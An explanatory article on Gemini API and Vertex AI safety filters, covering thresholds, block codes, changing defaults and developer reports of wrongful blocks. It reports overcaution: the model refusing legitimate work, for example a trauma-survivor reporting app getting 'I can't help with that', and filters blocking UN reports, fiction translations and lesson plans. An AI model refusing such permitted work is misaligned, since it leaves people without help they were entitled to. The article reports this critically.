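# Safety settings in Google's Gemini API and Vertex AI

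## How the filters work, according to Google's documentation

Gemini is Google's family of large language models. Developers build these models into products, such as a tutoring app or a customer service bot, by sending text to Google's servers through an application programming interface (API) and showing users the text that comes back. A request can also include safety settings, which specify how readily Google should block a prompt or a response for each category of harm. Google does this blocking with configurable filters, which are classifiers that run on its servers, separate from the model. It also runs core protections that no developer can adjust, such as the filter for child sexual abuse material.

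Google directs most developers to the Gemini API and those who need particular enterprise controls to Vertex AI, which adds tools for deploying and monitoring models and connects them to a customer's databases and access controls. (Vertex AI's Gemini service is now part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, though Google's code samples still use the old name.) *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Google's model APIs were processing nearly 32 billion tokens, or word fragments, a minute, up 40% in three months. At that volume, even rare filter errors would affect many requests, at least among developers who have the filters on.

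### One request, from prompt to answer

Google's *Safety settings*, the Gemini API's guide to the filters, gives the example (as of October 2026) of a developer writing video game dialogue, who may be willing to let more dangerous content through. To change the settings, the developer sends a request that names a model, includes the prompt and lists harm categories, each with a threshold. Any category not listed uses the default, which is Off for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

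Google's servers check the prompt first, according to *Understand and configure safety settings*, an October 2026 guide for Firebase, Google's toolkit for mobile and web apps. If the prompt fails, the model generates nothing and the developer gets a reason instead of an answer. If it passes, the model starts writing, and a second check covers its output. Generation stops when the model reaches a natural end, hits the length limit or trips a filter. If a filter stops it, the filter empties the field that would have held the answer. The filter sends no feedback to the model, according to *Safety and content filters*, the main Vertex AI guide (July 2026). The model therefore does not try again in milder words, and any retry must come from the developer's code.

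Google's documentation is inconsistent about whether the configurable filters check prompts on Vertex AI. Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, an overview from September 2026, lists as a drawback that these filters work only on responses. The Firebase guide, which covers both services, describes them as rating prompts too. Google's *GenerateContentResponse*, the technical reference for what Vertex AI sends back, lists SAFETY as a possible reason for blocking a prompt, but the table of prompt reasons in the main guide omits it. For the Gemini API, Google states clearly that a safety filter can block the input. A Vertex AI developer would be unwise to rely on the four main filters to stop a harmful prompt before it reaches the model.

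### Why an answer can go missing

When a configurable filter blocks a response, the developer sees the code SAFETY. Developers can set the filter's threshold, and loosening it may let the same content through.

Content blocked by core protections gets different codes. On Vertex AI the usual one is PROHIBITED_CONTENT. Google says this code "usually" means child sexual abuse material, but doesn't list what else it might mean. Another code, SPII, stands for sensitive personally identifiable information, such as a bank account number or a national ID. Safety settings have no effect on either kind of block.

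Unlike a filter block, a model refusal is text that the model itself writes, such as "I can't help with that", and the API returns it as a normal, successful answer. No filter has fired, so the finish code should be STOP. Google describes the filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behavior, so switching them all off will not make the model refuse less often. A developer who wants to change what the model will write has to change the prompt or the system instruction, which is the standing guidance that an app gives the model before the user's first message.

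Responses can also be missing or cut short for reasons unrelated to harm. RECITATION means that the response may copy an existing source, and MAX_TOKENS means that it reached its token limit. OTHER is a catch-all that can mean, for example, that the prompt was in a language Gemini does not support. Google also documents one case in which it overrides a developer's setting. When Gemini 2.0 generates an image and the system detects a minor in it, Google replaces any threshold looser than its own. The returned rating then includes a field showing the substituted threshold.

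### The categories

Both services have the same four main harm categories, but Google defines them in different words.

| Harm category | Gemini API guide, October 2026 | Vertex AI guide, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Abuse, threats, and content meant to bully, torment or ridicule | Threats, intimidation, bullying or abuse aimed at another individual |
| Hate speech | Promoting violence or inciting hatred against people because of certain attributes | Negative or harmful comments about identity or protected attributes |
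| Sexually explicit | Sexually explicit material | References to sexual acts, and other lewd content |
| Dangerous content | Promoting, facilitating or enabling dangerous activities | Promoting or enabling access to harmful goods, services and activities |

Read literally, the Vertex AI wording is broader in two places. A negative comment about someone's religion would count as hate speech even if it incited nothing, and a mere reference to a sexual act would count as sexually explicit. Google does not state whether the classifiers behind the two services differ in the same way. The Firebase guide describes dangerous content most concretely, including weapons, illegal goods and self-harm. It also lists a fifth category, civic integrity, for some models and regions.

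The jailbreak classifier is a filter that detects prompts that try to get around the model's safeguards. It is free and off by default. On Vertex AI, a developer turns it on by setting any threshold for it, including BLOCK_NONE, which makes it report without blocking.

### The thresholds

Each filter sorts content into four levels: NEGLIGIBLE, LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH. The threshold is the lowest level that the filter blocks, so the setting with "low" in its name is the strictest. Google AI Studio, a browser tool for trying out prompts, has plainer labels for the settings.

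| Threshold | Label in AI Studio | What the filter blocks | Ratings returned on Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE | Block most | LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH | Yes |
| BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE | Block some | MEDIUM and HIGH | Yes |
| BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH | Block few | HIGH | Yes |
| BLOCK_NONE | Block none (in November 2025) | Nothing | Yes |
| OFF | Off | Nothing | No |

OFF and BLOCK_NONE let the same content through, but the filter rates the content and sends the developer the ratings only under BLOCK_NONE. An app can use those ratings to apply its own rules, such as hiding a response from children but showing it to adults. In its Firebase guide, Google recommends BLOCK_NONE to anyone who already runs a moderation system.

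On Vertex AI, Google calls BLOCK_NONE a restricted field that some users cannot set on generally available models, meaning those past the preview stage. It places no such restriction on OFF, which blocks just as little but returns no safety ratings. Any customer can therefore run current models without configurable filtering, but needs special access to do so and still see what the filters would have caught. For a customer without that access, BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH is the least restrictive setting that still returns ratings.

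Google seems to have dropped the distinction in the Gemini API. Its guide listed both settings in November 2025, but the October 2026 edition lists only OFF.

### Probability and severity

A level can measure either probability or severity. The probability score is the filter's estimate of how likely the content is to belong to a harm category, and the severity score is its estimate of how bad the content would be. Google illustrates the difference with the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might get the higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader might consider the second more severe.

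The Gemini API blocks content based on the probability that it is unsafe, not its severity. If the filter assigned a higher probability to a sentence about a punch than to one about a slashing, a threshold between the two would block the milder sentence and allow the more violent one. Google acknowledges that content with a low probability of being unsafe can still cause severe harm, and tells developers to test for it.

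Vertex AI lets the developer choose between two methods. PROBABILITY uses only the probability score, as the Gemini API does. Despite its name, SEVERITY uses both the probability and severity scores, and under Google's definition of the thresholds, a high enough score on either one triggers a block. At any threshold, it therefore blocks everything that PROBABILITY would and possibly more. Some of this additional content may be harmless. Google gives medical and historical discussions of violence as examples of content with low probability and high severity.

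The Google Cloud console, the web page where Vertex AI customers can adjust the same settings, uses only probability scores. A developer who chooses a threshold by testing in the console and then moves to the API with the SEVERITY method may see blocks that never came up in testing.

### A blocked response, score by score

The Vertex AI guide includes a sample response that a filter blocked for dangerous content. The first three columns below give the sample's figures, and the last two follow from Google's rules.

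| Harm category | Probability | Severity | Blocked under PROBABILITY | Blocked under SEVERITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | 0.954 (HIGH) | 0.434 (MEDIUM) | At every active threshold | At every active threshold |
| Hate speech | 0.110 (NEGLIGIBLE) | 0.285 (LOW) | Never | Only at BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE |
| Harassment | 0.111 (NEGLIGIBLE) | 0.190 (NEGLIGIBLE) | Never | Never |
| Sexually explicit | 0.229 (NEGLIGIBLE) | 0.091 (NEGLIGIBLE) | Never | Never |

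For dangerous content, the choice of method makes no difference, because a HIGH probability is enough to block the response even at BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH. For hate speech, the method matters. The filter gives it a very low probability but a severity of LOW, one step above the bottom. Under the SEVERITY method with the strictest threshold, that is enough to block the whole response. Only dangerous content is marked "blocked" in the sample, so whoever produced it must have used a looser threshold for hate speech or the PROBABILITY method.

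The cut-offs between levels cannot be read from these numbers, because a higher score can have a lower label. Google's *Generate text with safety settings*, a page of code samples with their printed results, gives an example. The prompt asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark, and the system instruction tells the model to be as mean as possible. All four categories are set to BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE. In the Java version, a filter blocks the answer as harassment, with a severity of 0.221 labelled MEDIUM, while the higher hate speech score of 0.285 in the table above is labelled LOW.

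So the cut-offs seem to vary, either between categories or between versions of the filter, though this is an inference from a handful of samples because Google doesn't publish the cut-offs. Differences between categories don't explain the samples well on their own. Harassment is rated NEGLIGIBLE at 0.190 in one sample and MEDIUM at 0.221 in the other, so if the cut-offs varied only by category, the whole LOW band for harassment would have to fit within about 0.03. A change of version fits better, but the samples are poor evidence of which version produced them. In June 2026, the Python sample in Google's *Safety and content filters* used Gemini 2.5 Flash. By July, Google had changed the model to Gemini 3.5 Flash but left the printed scores identical. Developers who write moderation rules would do better to rely on the labels than on the raw scores, and to check both again when they move to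 a new model.

In the stubbed-toe example, the Java and Python runs are both blocked for harassment, while the Go run of the same prompt passes with a harassment probability of 0.0003. The model writes a different response each time and the filter rates that response, so the same prompt can be blocked once and pass on the next try. The target in this prompt is the universe, which doesn't fit easily under Google's definition of harassment as abuse of another individual. The filter deleted the blocked responses, so nobody can check what they contained, but they may have been harmless.

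### What the developer gets back

The older interface, `generateContent`, returns a structured record. If the filters block a prompt, the record has a `blockReason`. If they block a response, the record has a `finishReason` and a list of safety ratings, with the category responsible marked as blocked. Each rating gives a probability level. Vertex AI's ratings, unlike the Gemini API's, also include the severity level and the two numerical scores. Neither service returns the blocked text.

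Google now recommends a newer interface, the Interactions API, for all new projects. When a filter blocks something there, the API returns an error with HTTP status 400 (bad request) and a short code for the cause. The codes `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` and `blocklist` always refer to the input, while `safety` can refer to either the input or the response. Google's sample error contains the phrase "safety violations (harmful content)" and a suggestion to change the input, but no category or score. If a filter blocks a long task running in the background, the task's status changes to `failed` and the same code appears in its list of errors.

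Developers on the old interface could see that harassment was the problem and at what level, but the sample error doesn't distinguish harassment from hate speech, or show whether the problem was in the prompt or the answer. Google's *Gemini Interactions API*, the reference for the new interface (September 2026), also lists no field for safety ratings among the properties of an interaction. Without ratings to return, BLOCK_NONE would do nothing that OFF doesn't, which may be why it is no longer in the Gemini API's guide. In AI Studio, developers can still see the category and probability by pointing at the "Content blocked" message.

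### Where Google's current pages disagree

Google describes what the core protections cover in at least four ways. The Gemini API guide (October 2026) says they block "core harms" and gives child safety as the only example. The Vertex AI guide (July 2026) lists child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information. The September 2026 overview lists child sexual abuse material and the copying of copyrighted text, but not personal information. The Firebase guide (October 2026) gives the broadest account, listing child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, as well as separate filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data.

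The gap matters most for cyberattacks and weapons, because if a core protection covers them, a security company cannot lift it by changing a threshold. Google describes the wider list as protections built into the Gemini models, which could include trained refusals. This may explain the gap, and many of these "blocks" would then be model refusals returned as ordinary text. It is unclear from the documentation whether this is the case.

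Google's documentation also gives conflicting defaults for the blocking method on Vertex AI. The July 2026 guide lists SEVERITY as the default. The June edition made an exception for models older than Gemini 1.5, which default to PROBABILITY. But the *SafetySetting* reference page, last updated on 27 October 2025, lists the probability score as the default in all cases. That page carries a notice that Google no longer updates the Vertex AI documentation, so the guide is probably right about current models. The hate speech row above shows why the default matters, and developers can avoid relying on it by setting the method explicitly.

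The July 2026 guide gives two different defaults for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same page. Its list of thresholds gives OFF as the default for that model and all later ones, but its instructions for sending a raw web request, which suggest using the same model, label BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE as the default. OFF matches the Gemini API guide and Google's cloud blog, so the BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE label looks like a leftover from an earlier edition. Still, setting every threshold explicitly is safer for anyone who needs a filter to be on.

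### Errors and filter versions

Google says in the Vertex AI guide that the filters "might occasionally block benign content or miss harmful content", and the September overview lists false positives and false negatives among their risks. Neither page gives an error rate. In the overview, Google also says the filters are robust against jailbreaks because they are independent of the model. That is a sensible reason to expect some robustness, since fooling the model does not automatically fool a separate classifier, but Google gives no measurements to support the claim. It recommends trying different settings and looking at the results.

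Such testing is more useful if the filter stays the same afterwards. On Vertex AI, the configurable filters have no version numbers of their own, but Google says that it does not update the filter for a model version it has already released, though it may change the filter for a future one. If that holds, and a developer stays on one model version, the configurable filter should stay the same for as long as that version is available. A sudden rise in SAFETY blocks would then have to come from different prompts, different settings or ordinary variation in the model's output. Google does not make the same promise about the core protections, so it could change them at any time, and an app might then start to receive PROHIBITED_CONTENT for prompts that used to pass.

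## How the categories and defaults have changed since 2023

In 2023, the API by default filtered content with a medium or higher probability of harm in every category. Current Gemini models apply no configurable filtering by default. Google made the main change on 24 September 2024, but only for new models, so for more than a year the default depended on the model and sometimes on the category.

The table covers the Gemini API and the PaLM API that came before it.

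| Date | Models | Adjustable categories | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PaLM | Derogatory, toxic, sexual, violent, dangerous, medical | Medium and above (probably low and above for derogatory and toxic) |
| July 2024 | All Gemini models | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous | Medium and above |
| 24 September 2024 | Gemini 1.5 "-002" | The same four, plus civic integrity | No filters applied |
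| April 2025 | Stable models from 1.5 "-002" onwards | The same five | BLOCK_NONE, with separate rules for civic integrity |
| April 2025 | All other models | The same five | Medium and above, with separate rules for civic integrity |
| October 2026 | Gemini 2.5 and later | The main four, plus jailbreak | OFF |

### PaLM and the first Gemini models

PaLM was Google's family of language models before Gemini. Its API had six harm categories, and the medical one covered any content related to medical topics, harmful or not. In the PaLM guide, Google suggested that an app for studying for medical exams might need a looser setting for that category.

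The overview in that guide gives medium and above as the default for all six categories, but a table further down gives a stricter default, low and above, for derogatory and toxic content. The table is probably right, because the guide also says that the default depends on the category.

Google launched the Gemini API on 13 December 2023. In its release notes, Google mentioned "Different Safety Settings and SafetyRating categories" but did not list them. By July 2024, Google had dropped the violent and medical categories from its Gemini API guide and listed the four that remain today, with a default setting of blocking at medium and above for each.

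Google gave the new harassment category PaLM's definition of derogatory content, word for word, and gave the new hate speech category PaLM's definition of toxic content. As written, the hate speech filter covered anything "rude, disrespectful, or profane", which would include ordinary swearing. The harassment filter covered negative comments about identity, which Vertex AI calls hate speech. Both definitions were still in the guide in November 2025, and Google had rewritten them by October 2026. It is unclear whether the filters ever worked as the old definitions described, so a hate speech block from 2024 may have been a response to rudeness alone.

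With Gemini 1.5, released in spring 2024, Google changed Vertex AI's default blocking method from PROBABILITY to SEVERITY, so the same threshold could block more content after an upgrade.

### The change of 24 September 2024

*Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) announced gemini-1.5-pro-002 and gemini-1.5-flash-002. "Updated default filter settings" was the last of four bullet points at the top, below the price cut and the speed gains.

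Google explained the change in one short paragraph. It wrote that it had improved the models' ability to follow instructions "while balancing safety". It would keep offering the filters but not apply them by default to the new models, so developers could choose the configuration that suited their use. The announcement gives no figures for how often the filters had blocked harmless answers or how much harmful text the new models would produce without them.

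In a personal blog post, *Updated production-ready Gemini models*, Simon Willison took this to mean that the filters were "now turned down to minimum by default" and called it "a welcome change" without explaining why. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick also promised fewer refusals from the models themselves, so a developer who upgraded might have seen fewer missing answers for two reasons.

Google's release notes for the same day list the new models and the civic integrity filter but don't mention the new default.

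Some apps may have lost their filtering without any change to their code. Developers can request a model by an alias, a name that Google points at a version it chooses. On 24 September, Google pointed `gemini-1.5-pro-latest` and `gemini-1.5-flash-latest` at the new versions, and in November it did the same with `gemini-1.5-flash`. If the default followed the model version, as Google's later documentation indicates, an app that used one of these aliases and set no thresholds went from medium-and-above filtering to none on the day of the switch. Developers could avoid this by requesting the "-001" version by name or setting thresholds explicitly.

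### Mixed defaults in 2025

By 24 April 2025, the date on a third-party copy of the Gemini API guide, Google had extended the September change to newer stable models. Except for civic integrity, which had its own rules, the default was BLOCK_NONE for the two "-002" models and all newer stable ones, and BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE for everything else.

Read literally, this meant that a preview model had its filters on by default and the stable version that replaced it had them off. If a team set no thresholds, tested its app on the preview and launched on the stable version, it would have tested with filters that were off for its users.

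Google shut down the Gemini 1.5 models on 29 September 2025. By November, it had removed their names from the rule, which now gave BLOCK_NONE as the default for all newer stable models without specifying which models they were newer than. The same edition still included the 2024 sentence saying that the settings block medium and above by default.

Firebase's documentation was also out of date. In May 2025, Google's *Understand and use safety settings* still listed blocking at medium and above as the default for all categories. The Spanish edition, *Comprende y usa la configuración de seguridad*, still did in August 2026, perhaps because the translation had not been updated. Such errors are risky because a developer who trusts them will think a filter is on when it is off.

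The current rule is simpler. The default is off for Gemini 2.5 and later models, on both the Gemini API and Vertex AI. The release notes don't give the date when the Gemini API's default changed from BLOCK_NONE to OFF, but neither setting blocks anything. The rule excludes few remaining models, since Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite on 1 June 2026.

### The rise and fall of the civic integrity filter

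Google released the civic integrity filter for "election-related queries" on the same day it stopped applying the other filters to new models. The US presidential election was six weeks away, but Google gave no reason for the timing in the release notes.

Developers had spotted the civic integrity category about a month earlier. In *New safety category "civic integrity"?*, afirstenberg (2024) replied on 28 August to someone who had found it in AI Studio with no documentation. Posters in the thread worked out that it appeared only for the newest experimental models, three of which Google had released the day before. One later reported triggering it by asking for a fix to an image picker in a web form, which, if accurate, was clearly over-blocking.

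Google added the civic integrity category to a Python library on 23 September 2024, together with the OFF threshold, according to the library's *Changelog*. It added the category to the JavaScript library on 26 February 2025, in *feat(enums.ts): add HARM_CATEGORY_CIVIC_INTEGRITY* (2025).

AI Studio also gained a switch called "Enhanced Civic Answers". In a late 2024 thread, *"Enhanced Civic Answers" in Safety Settings?*, pcfrankplads wrote that it was on by default. According to a reply, it was meant to reduce harmful and biased answers to election-related prompts. It is unclear how the switch related to the filter.

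By April 2025, the default for the civic integrity filter depended on both the model and the product. It was BLOCK_NONE everywhere for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.0 Flash-Lite and an experimental 2.0 Pro. For all other models it was BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE, the strictest setting, but only in AI Studio. The guide gave no default for Gemini 1.5 Pro in the API, so a developer who tested election questions on that model in AI Studio could see blocks that might not happen in the finished app.

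Google then dropped the filter in stages. By September 2025, Google's reference for a Vertex AI library marked the category as deprecated and the election filter as no longer supported, but the main Gemini API guide still listed the category in November. Ystone asked which page was correct in *Inconsistent behavior of HARM_CATEGORY_CIVIC_INTEGRITY in the documentation*. Someone replied that they would check with the engineering team, but Ystone was still asking for an update two weeks later.

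By October 2026, Google had removed the category from the main guide but still listed it for Firebase, for "select models and regions". The Firebase definition covers content that might mislead voters or undermine elections. This is narrower than the original definition, "election-related queries", which would include a question about when the polls close. Vertex AI's reference lists the filter as unsupported, so a developer would be unwise to rely on it without testing.

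### Two additions with no launch date

Google's release notes, which run to 13 October 2026, have no entry for the jailbreak category, so the best evidence of when it arrived comes from software libraries. Google's reference for the Vertex AI .NET library included it by 15 October 2025. NewReleases' *pypi google-genai 1.46.0* (2025), a copy of Google's notes for its main Python library, lists it as a new feature on 21 October. These dates show when developers could write the category into their code, but the classifier may have begun working at a different time. The Gemini API guide did not list the category in November 2025 but did by October 2026.

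It is harder to date the arrival of safety settings in the Interactions API, because the release notes don't show whether developers could use them from the start. Google launched the API in beta on 11 December 2025. It later left beta and replaced `generateContent` throughout the documentation, according to The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents*. By October 2026, the guide showed how to set safety thresholds through the API.

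### Should the filters be off by default?

Google's stated reason for its default settings has changed. In 2024, Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick stressed that developers should decide what suits their use. The October 2026 guide instead reads, "Due to the model's inherent safety, additional filters are Off by default."

Google's advice about the default safety settings has hardly changed since PaLM, but its effect has reversed. Google told PaLM developers that the default suited most uses and that they should adjust the settings only if their app consistently needed it, which discouraged them from loosening the filters. The default is now no filters, so nearly the same advice discourages developers from turning them on.

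There is a reasonable case for the current default. A filter that deletes an answer leaves the developer with nothing to show or inspect, and one poster in the civic integrity thread called the old defaults "wasteful for developers" for a similar reason. Developers also usually know whether a violent passage is going into a crime novel or a children's homework app, which Google cannot know, and they can turn on a filter with a few lines of code.

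But the default matters most for developers who never change it, because their users have only the model's own training and the core protections. In an overview of safety on Vertex AI, Google recommends relying on the default protections for "workflows where no malicious input is expected", and warns that motivated attackers may still succeed. Developers of a public chatbot can expect some malicious input, so by Google's guidance many apps need more than the default. They won't get it unless someone on the team reads that page and acts on it.

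The appeal to the model's inherent safety also fits poorly with Google's argument that the filters are a layer of defense independent of the model. A safer model should need that layer less often, but when someone does get past the model's training, an app on the default settings has no configurable filter to catch the output.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often current models produce harmful text, especially under attack, and how often the filters block harmless text. The current default is probably right for an app used only by trusted employees, but for a public app it seems safer to start with the filters on and loosen them after testing.

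### How the classifiers themselves changed

This history covers the settings but little about the classifiers, which Google can change with each new model even if the threshold names stay the same.

One developer's test suggests that such changes could be large. In *Safety Settings not being applied correctly*, ChrisMICDUP set every category to BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH and sent both versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro the same message, which contained obscenities and a threat to kill. With "-001", a filter stopped the answer and rated it HIGH for harassment and dangerous content, while with "-002" no rating was above LOW.

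A reply in the thread attributed this to changes in the filters, which is plausible. The test code reads the ratings for the model's answer, not for the message, so a milder answer from the newer model could also explain it. Results also varied between runs on "-002", so a single comparison cannot show which explanation is right.

Google keeps a dated record of filter changes for Model Armor, a separate product with filters for the same four categories. The *Model Armor filter version history* has an entry for 20 July 2026 about an upgrade to improve accuracy and reduce false positives. There seems to be no public equivalent for the Gemini filters. If an app's blocking rate changes after it moves to a new model, its developer can check whether the default changed but cannot look up whether Google also changed the classifier.

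## What developers have reported

Developers often complain on Google's forums that Gemini blocks harmless material even with every safety setting at its loosest. Most of them blame the settings, but the codes and wording they quote often point to the model or to a core protection that the settings don't control. In at least one case, though, the settings were clearly at fault.

### A setting that did not work

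In early January 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash was blocking content that developers had set it to allow. The thread *Flash 2-0 doesn't respect BLOCK_NONE on ALL harm categories* describes a case on the Gemini API with all four main categories set to BLOCK_NONE. The response had the code SAFETY, a HIGH rating for sexually explicit content and `blocked: true`. Other Gemini models with the same settings also rated the content HIGH, but returned it.

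The code and the rating both belong to the configurable filter. The developer agreed that the content was sexual, so the classifier had rated it correctly and the service had failed to apply the threshold.

The workaround was to send OFF instead of BLOCK_NONE, as Tim_Zaplatov (2025) told another developer on 7 January in *Safety settings 2025 Update?*. Other models returned an error if they received OFF, so an app that used several models needed different settings for each. The other developer wrote in the same thread that harassment blocks had taken down all their services, and that OFF had worked for a while and then stopped. Someone replied to the original complaint that something seemed to be going wrong and promised to investigate. The next poster thanked them as "Logan", presumably Logan Kilpatrick, the head of AI Studio and co-author of the 2024 announcement about defaults.

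Gemini 2.5 Flash may have had a similar fault. In *Safety settings reset to defaults under specific conditions*, a developer shared a script that attached an outside tool server to the model, after which the BLOCK_NONE settings reportedly stopped applying. The developer implied that the defaults still blocked harmful content, which is odd because Google's 2025 guide listed BLOCK_NONE as the default for newer stable models.

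The configurable filter sometimes blocked output that developers wanted, even when it worked as configured. In *Is the Gemini API basically useless for PG-13 romance stories?*, a game developer who wanted characters to be able to kiss found that the API blocked the output, with a MEDIUM rating for sexually explicit content. If the threshold was at the old default, that rating was enough to block the scene, and changing the threshold to BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH should have allowed it.

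### The trauma-support app of May 2025

Jack Darcy, a software developer and security researcher in Brisbane, built software that turned survivors' accounts of sexual violence into structured reports for legal use. According to Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support*, which drew on Darcy's interview with The Register, its users included therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies. The software stopped working properly after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 on 6 May 2025.

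A post on Google's developer forum, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, is almost certainly about the same software. The developer wrote that survivors used to be able to turn off the app's own filtering and still get a compassionate, well-organized response. With the new model, they got "I can't help with that" or empty boilerplate, even with every Gemini filter disabled. The developer had been arranging a contract with Google worth five figures a month.

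Darcy told The Register that some users got stuck in the middle of intake interviews with clients. InnerPiece, another developer's app for people with post-traumatic stress disorder or a history of abuse, reportedly began telling users that their experiences were too explicit to process.

According to a reply to the forum post, Google had redirected requests for an earlier preview, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, to the May version without warning, so some developers were using the new model without having chosen it. Developers protested about this in a separate thread, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, and someone later added "Still silence from Google" to its title. Google confirmed to the press that it knew of Darcy's report but did not explain what had changed.

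The safety settings may have worked as documented while the model behind them changed, although Techzine described the episode as a failure of the settings. The quoted reply "I can't help with that" looks like a model refusal, not a filter block. The finish codes would help to confirm this, but neither Techzine nor the forum post includes them. A core protection could also have blocked some requests, especially if a survivor was describing childhood abuse.

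One forum user objected that the May preview was meant for testing and feedback, not for production. That is a fair criticism of a service whose users may be in crisis, but it doesn't excuse the silent redirect. A developer who requests a model with a date in its name expects that version, and even someone only running tests needs to know which model produced the results.

### Prohibited content in ordinary documents

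Other developers got PROHIBITED_CONTENT, the core-protection code that usually signals child sexual abuse material and that no safety setting affects.

In *Getting blocked by Safety Settings on UN reports*, a Vertex AI customer reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected a UNICEF report as prohibited content, even though the customer had special access to BLOCK_NONE and had applied it to all four categories. Another user suggested changing one category to BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH, which could not have helped because it is stricter than BLOCK_NONE. UNICEF often writes about child abuse, so the most likely cause is a child safety filter that failed to distinguish a report about abuse from abusive material.

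Fiction can trigger the same code. In *Completely absurd "Prohibited Content" blocks on literal fiction translations*, a Gemini API user reported 20 blocks in a row while translating the fantasy novel *Versatile Mage* into Ukrainian. The chapter featured a spirit that changes between a childlike form and an "enticing" adult one, and used an anime term for a young girl. The user said there was nothing sexual in it, but it's easy to see why a strict child safety filter blocked it. More troublingly, someone translating Japanese novels into Chinese replied that their blocked passages included a child too nervous to sleep in a new home and two children huddled under a blanket.

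Some of the other cases have no obvious link to children:

- A company serving Turkish lawyers reported in *False-positive PROHIBITED_CONTENT block on legitimate legal-professional content* that `gemini-flash-latest` had rejected a query about a client's personal relationship in a fraud case. The company knew that safety settings could not change this.
- pfc, in *Increasing 'PROHIBITED_CONTENT' Errors with gemini-2.5-pro Model*, got a block after sending only "Slm", a Turkish abbreviation for "hello". Someone else tested the word in AI Studio and could not reproduce the block.
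- A developer translating a lesson plan into Filipino, in *Wrongfully blocked and flagged text as PROHIBITED_CONTENT and BLOCKLIST*, got both of the codes in the title with every setting at BLOCK_NONE.
- Parakh_Agarwal, in *Getting PROHIBITED_CONTENT error with Gemini 3 pro API*, received an error blaming an input image, although the usage record for the request listed only text.

The lesson plan is probably the most useful evidence here, because the developer posted the prompt and anyone could run it again. A repeatable prompt would also help explain why the Turkish greeting was blocked. The block may have been a passing fault, or the app may have sent other text with the greeting, such as a system instruction.

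The code may also cover more than abuse material. In *Why aren't the developers providing any comments about the new censorship system?*, an AI Studio user removed the words "from star wars" from a blocked prompt, found that it then worked, and concluded that the original block was a mislabeled copyright block. This explanation is plausible because one of Google's overviews lists copyright among the core protections, but one successful retry is weak evidence because the same prompt can pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

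### Vanishing answers in AI Studio

The largest group of complaints began in March 2026. AI Studio users saw answers appear and then vanish, leaving only the words "Content blocked". Previously, a filter stopped the text partway, and users could keep what had already appeared. Balinor, who made a table comparing the old and new behavior, dated the change to around 10 or 11 March.

The main thread is *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*. Many of its posters use the model for fiction or role-play, some of it openly erotic, but the examples they gave were often mundane, such as a baby eating ice cream or a waiter recommending wine. One person was analyzing articles and subtitles for work, and another was correcting spelling in their own text with the filters set to OFF.

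These blocks must come from a filter that checks responses, because a model refusal would not erase an answer the model had already written. It probably isn't one of the configurable filters, because users had turned those off and the labels they saw included "Prohibited content". In *Why am i still seeing "Content blocked?*, someone replying on Google's behalf told a Gemini 3 Pro user that some underlying filters "cannot be turned off". That would explain why the sliders in AI Studio seemed to do nothing.

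It is less clear whether the filter became stricter. Deleting a whole answer is much more annoying than cutting it short, so complaints would have risen even if the filter had been triggered no more often. But one user in *New Censorship in Google AI Studio* reported losing more than half of all responses, which sounds like more than a change of display. Another user saw the problem on the desktop site but not on the mobile version, which suggests that the web page played some part.

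A prompt's language may also affect whether it is blocked. A Russian speaker suspected that the filter was reacting to words with two meanings, such as the word for laundry, which can also mean underwear. The same page includes a report of a "Prohibited content" block on a Russian sentence about JPG compression. An Iranian user found that a request blocked repeatedly in Persian went through every time in English. *Sensitivity of AI Studio filters to repeated prompts and regenerations* traced the block on a long technical prompt to one harmless Persian sentence. These comparisons are better evidence than a lone complaint because most of the request stayed the same. They make it reasonable to suspect that the filters perform worse outside English, but a proper test would need many prompts, each run several times in both languages.

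### What Google said, and whether the API was affected

Google's answers were brief. In *Content blocked bug*, someone users took to be a Google employee called the change a "safety check related update", so the new behavior was apparently intentional. The thread also includes a later promise to pass feedback on to the team, and complaints from users that blocked answers still counted against their quotas and that paying customers were charged for them.

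Kilpatrick replied but did not address the main question. In *Why expose safety controls in AI Studio if they don’t actually work?*, a reply that users attribute to Kilpatrick described the visible settings as "a very old set of safety filters", kept as a fallback for early Gemini models and no longer relevant in most cases. Users say Kilpatrick also asked for examples, which they supplied. About a month later, Kilpatrick posted in the main thread that the team had been asked to look into some unwanted error messages, which should now be gone. Posters pointed out that they had been asking about the filter.

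Some users suspected that Google had changed its terms in response, because the 23 March 2026 version described AI Studio and the Gemini API as "not for consumer use". Another user found the same wording in the 18 December 2025 version, which was dated nearly three months before the trouble started.

By July, one user found the filter milder than two months earlier, while others still called it unpredictable. The dispute has no clear ending, and a topic list below a post by Balinor shows the main thread still active on 20 November 2026, with 322 replies and 22,303 views.

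Reports conflict on whether the change reached the API. One poster wrote that the API had the filter too, but that a separate chat program still showed what the model had written. Another said that their own app and Google's command-line tool did not have the filter. API users do get prohibited-content blocks, as the translators' reports show, but text suddenly disappearing from the screen seems to be mainly an AI Studio problem. A simple check would be to run the same prompt through AI Studio and the API and compare the codes.

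### Getting access to BLOCK_NONE

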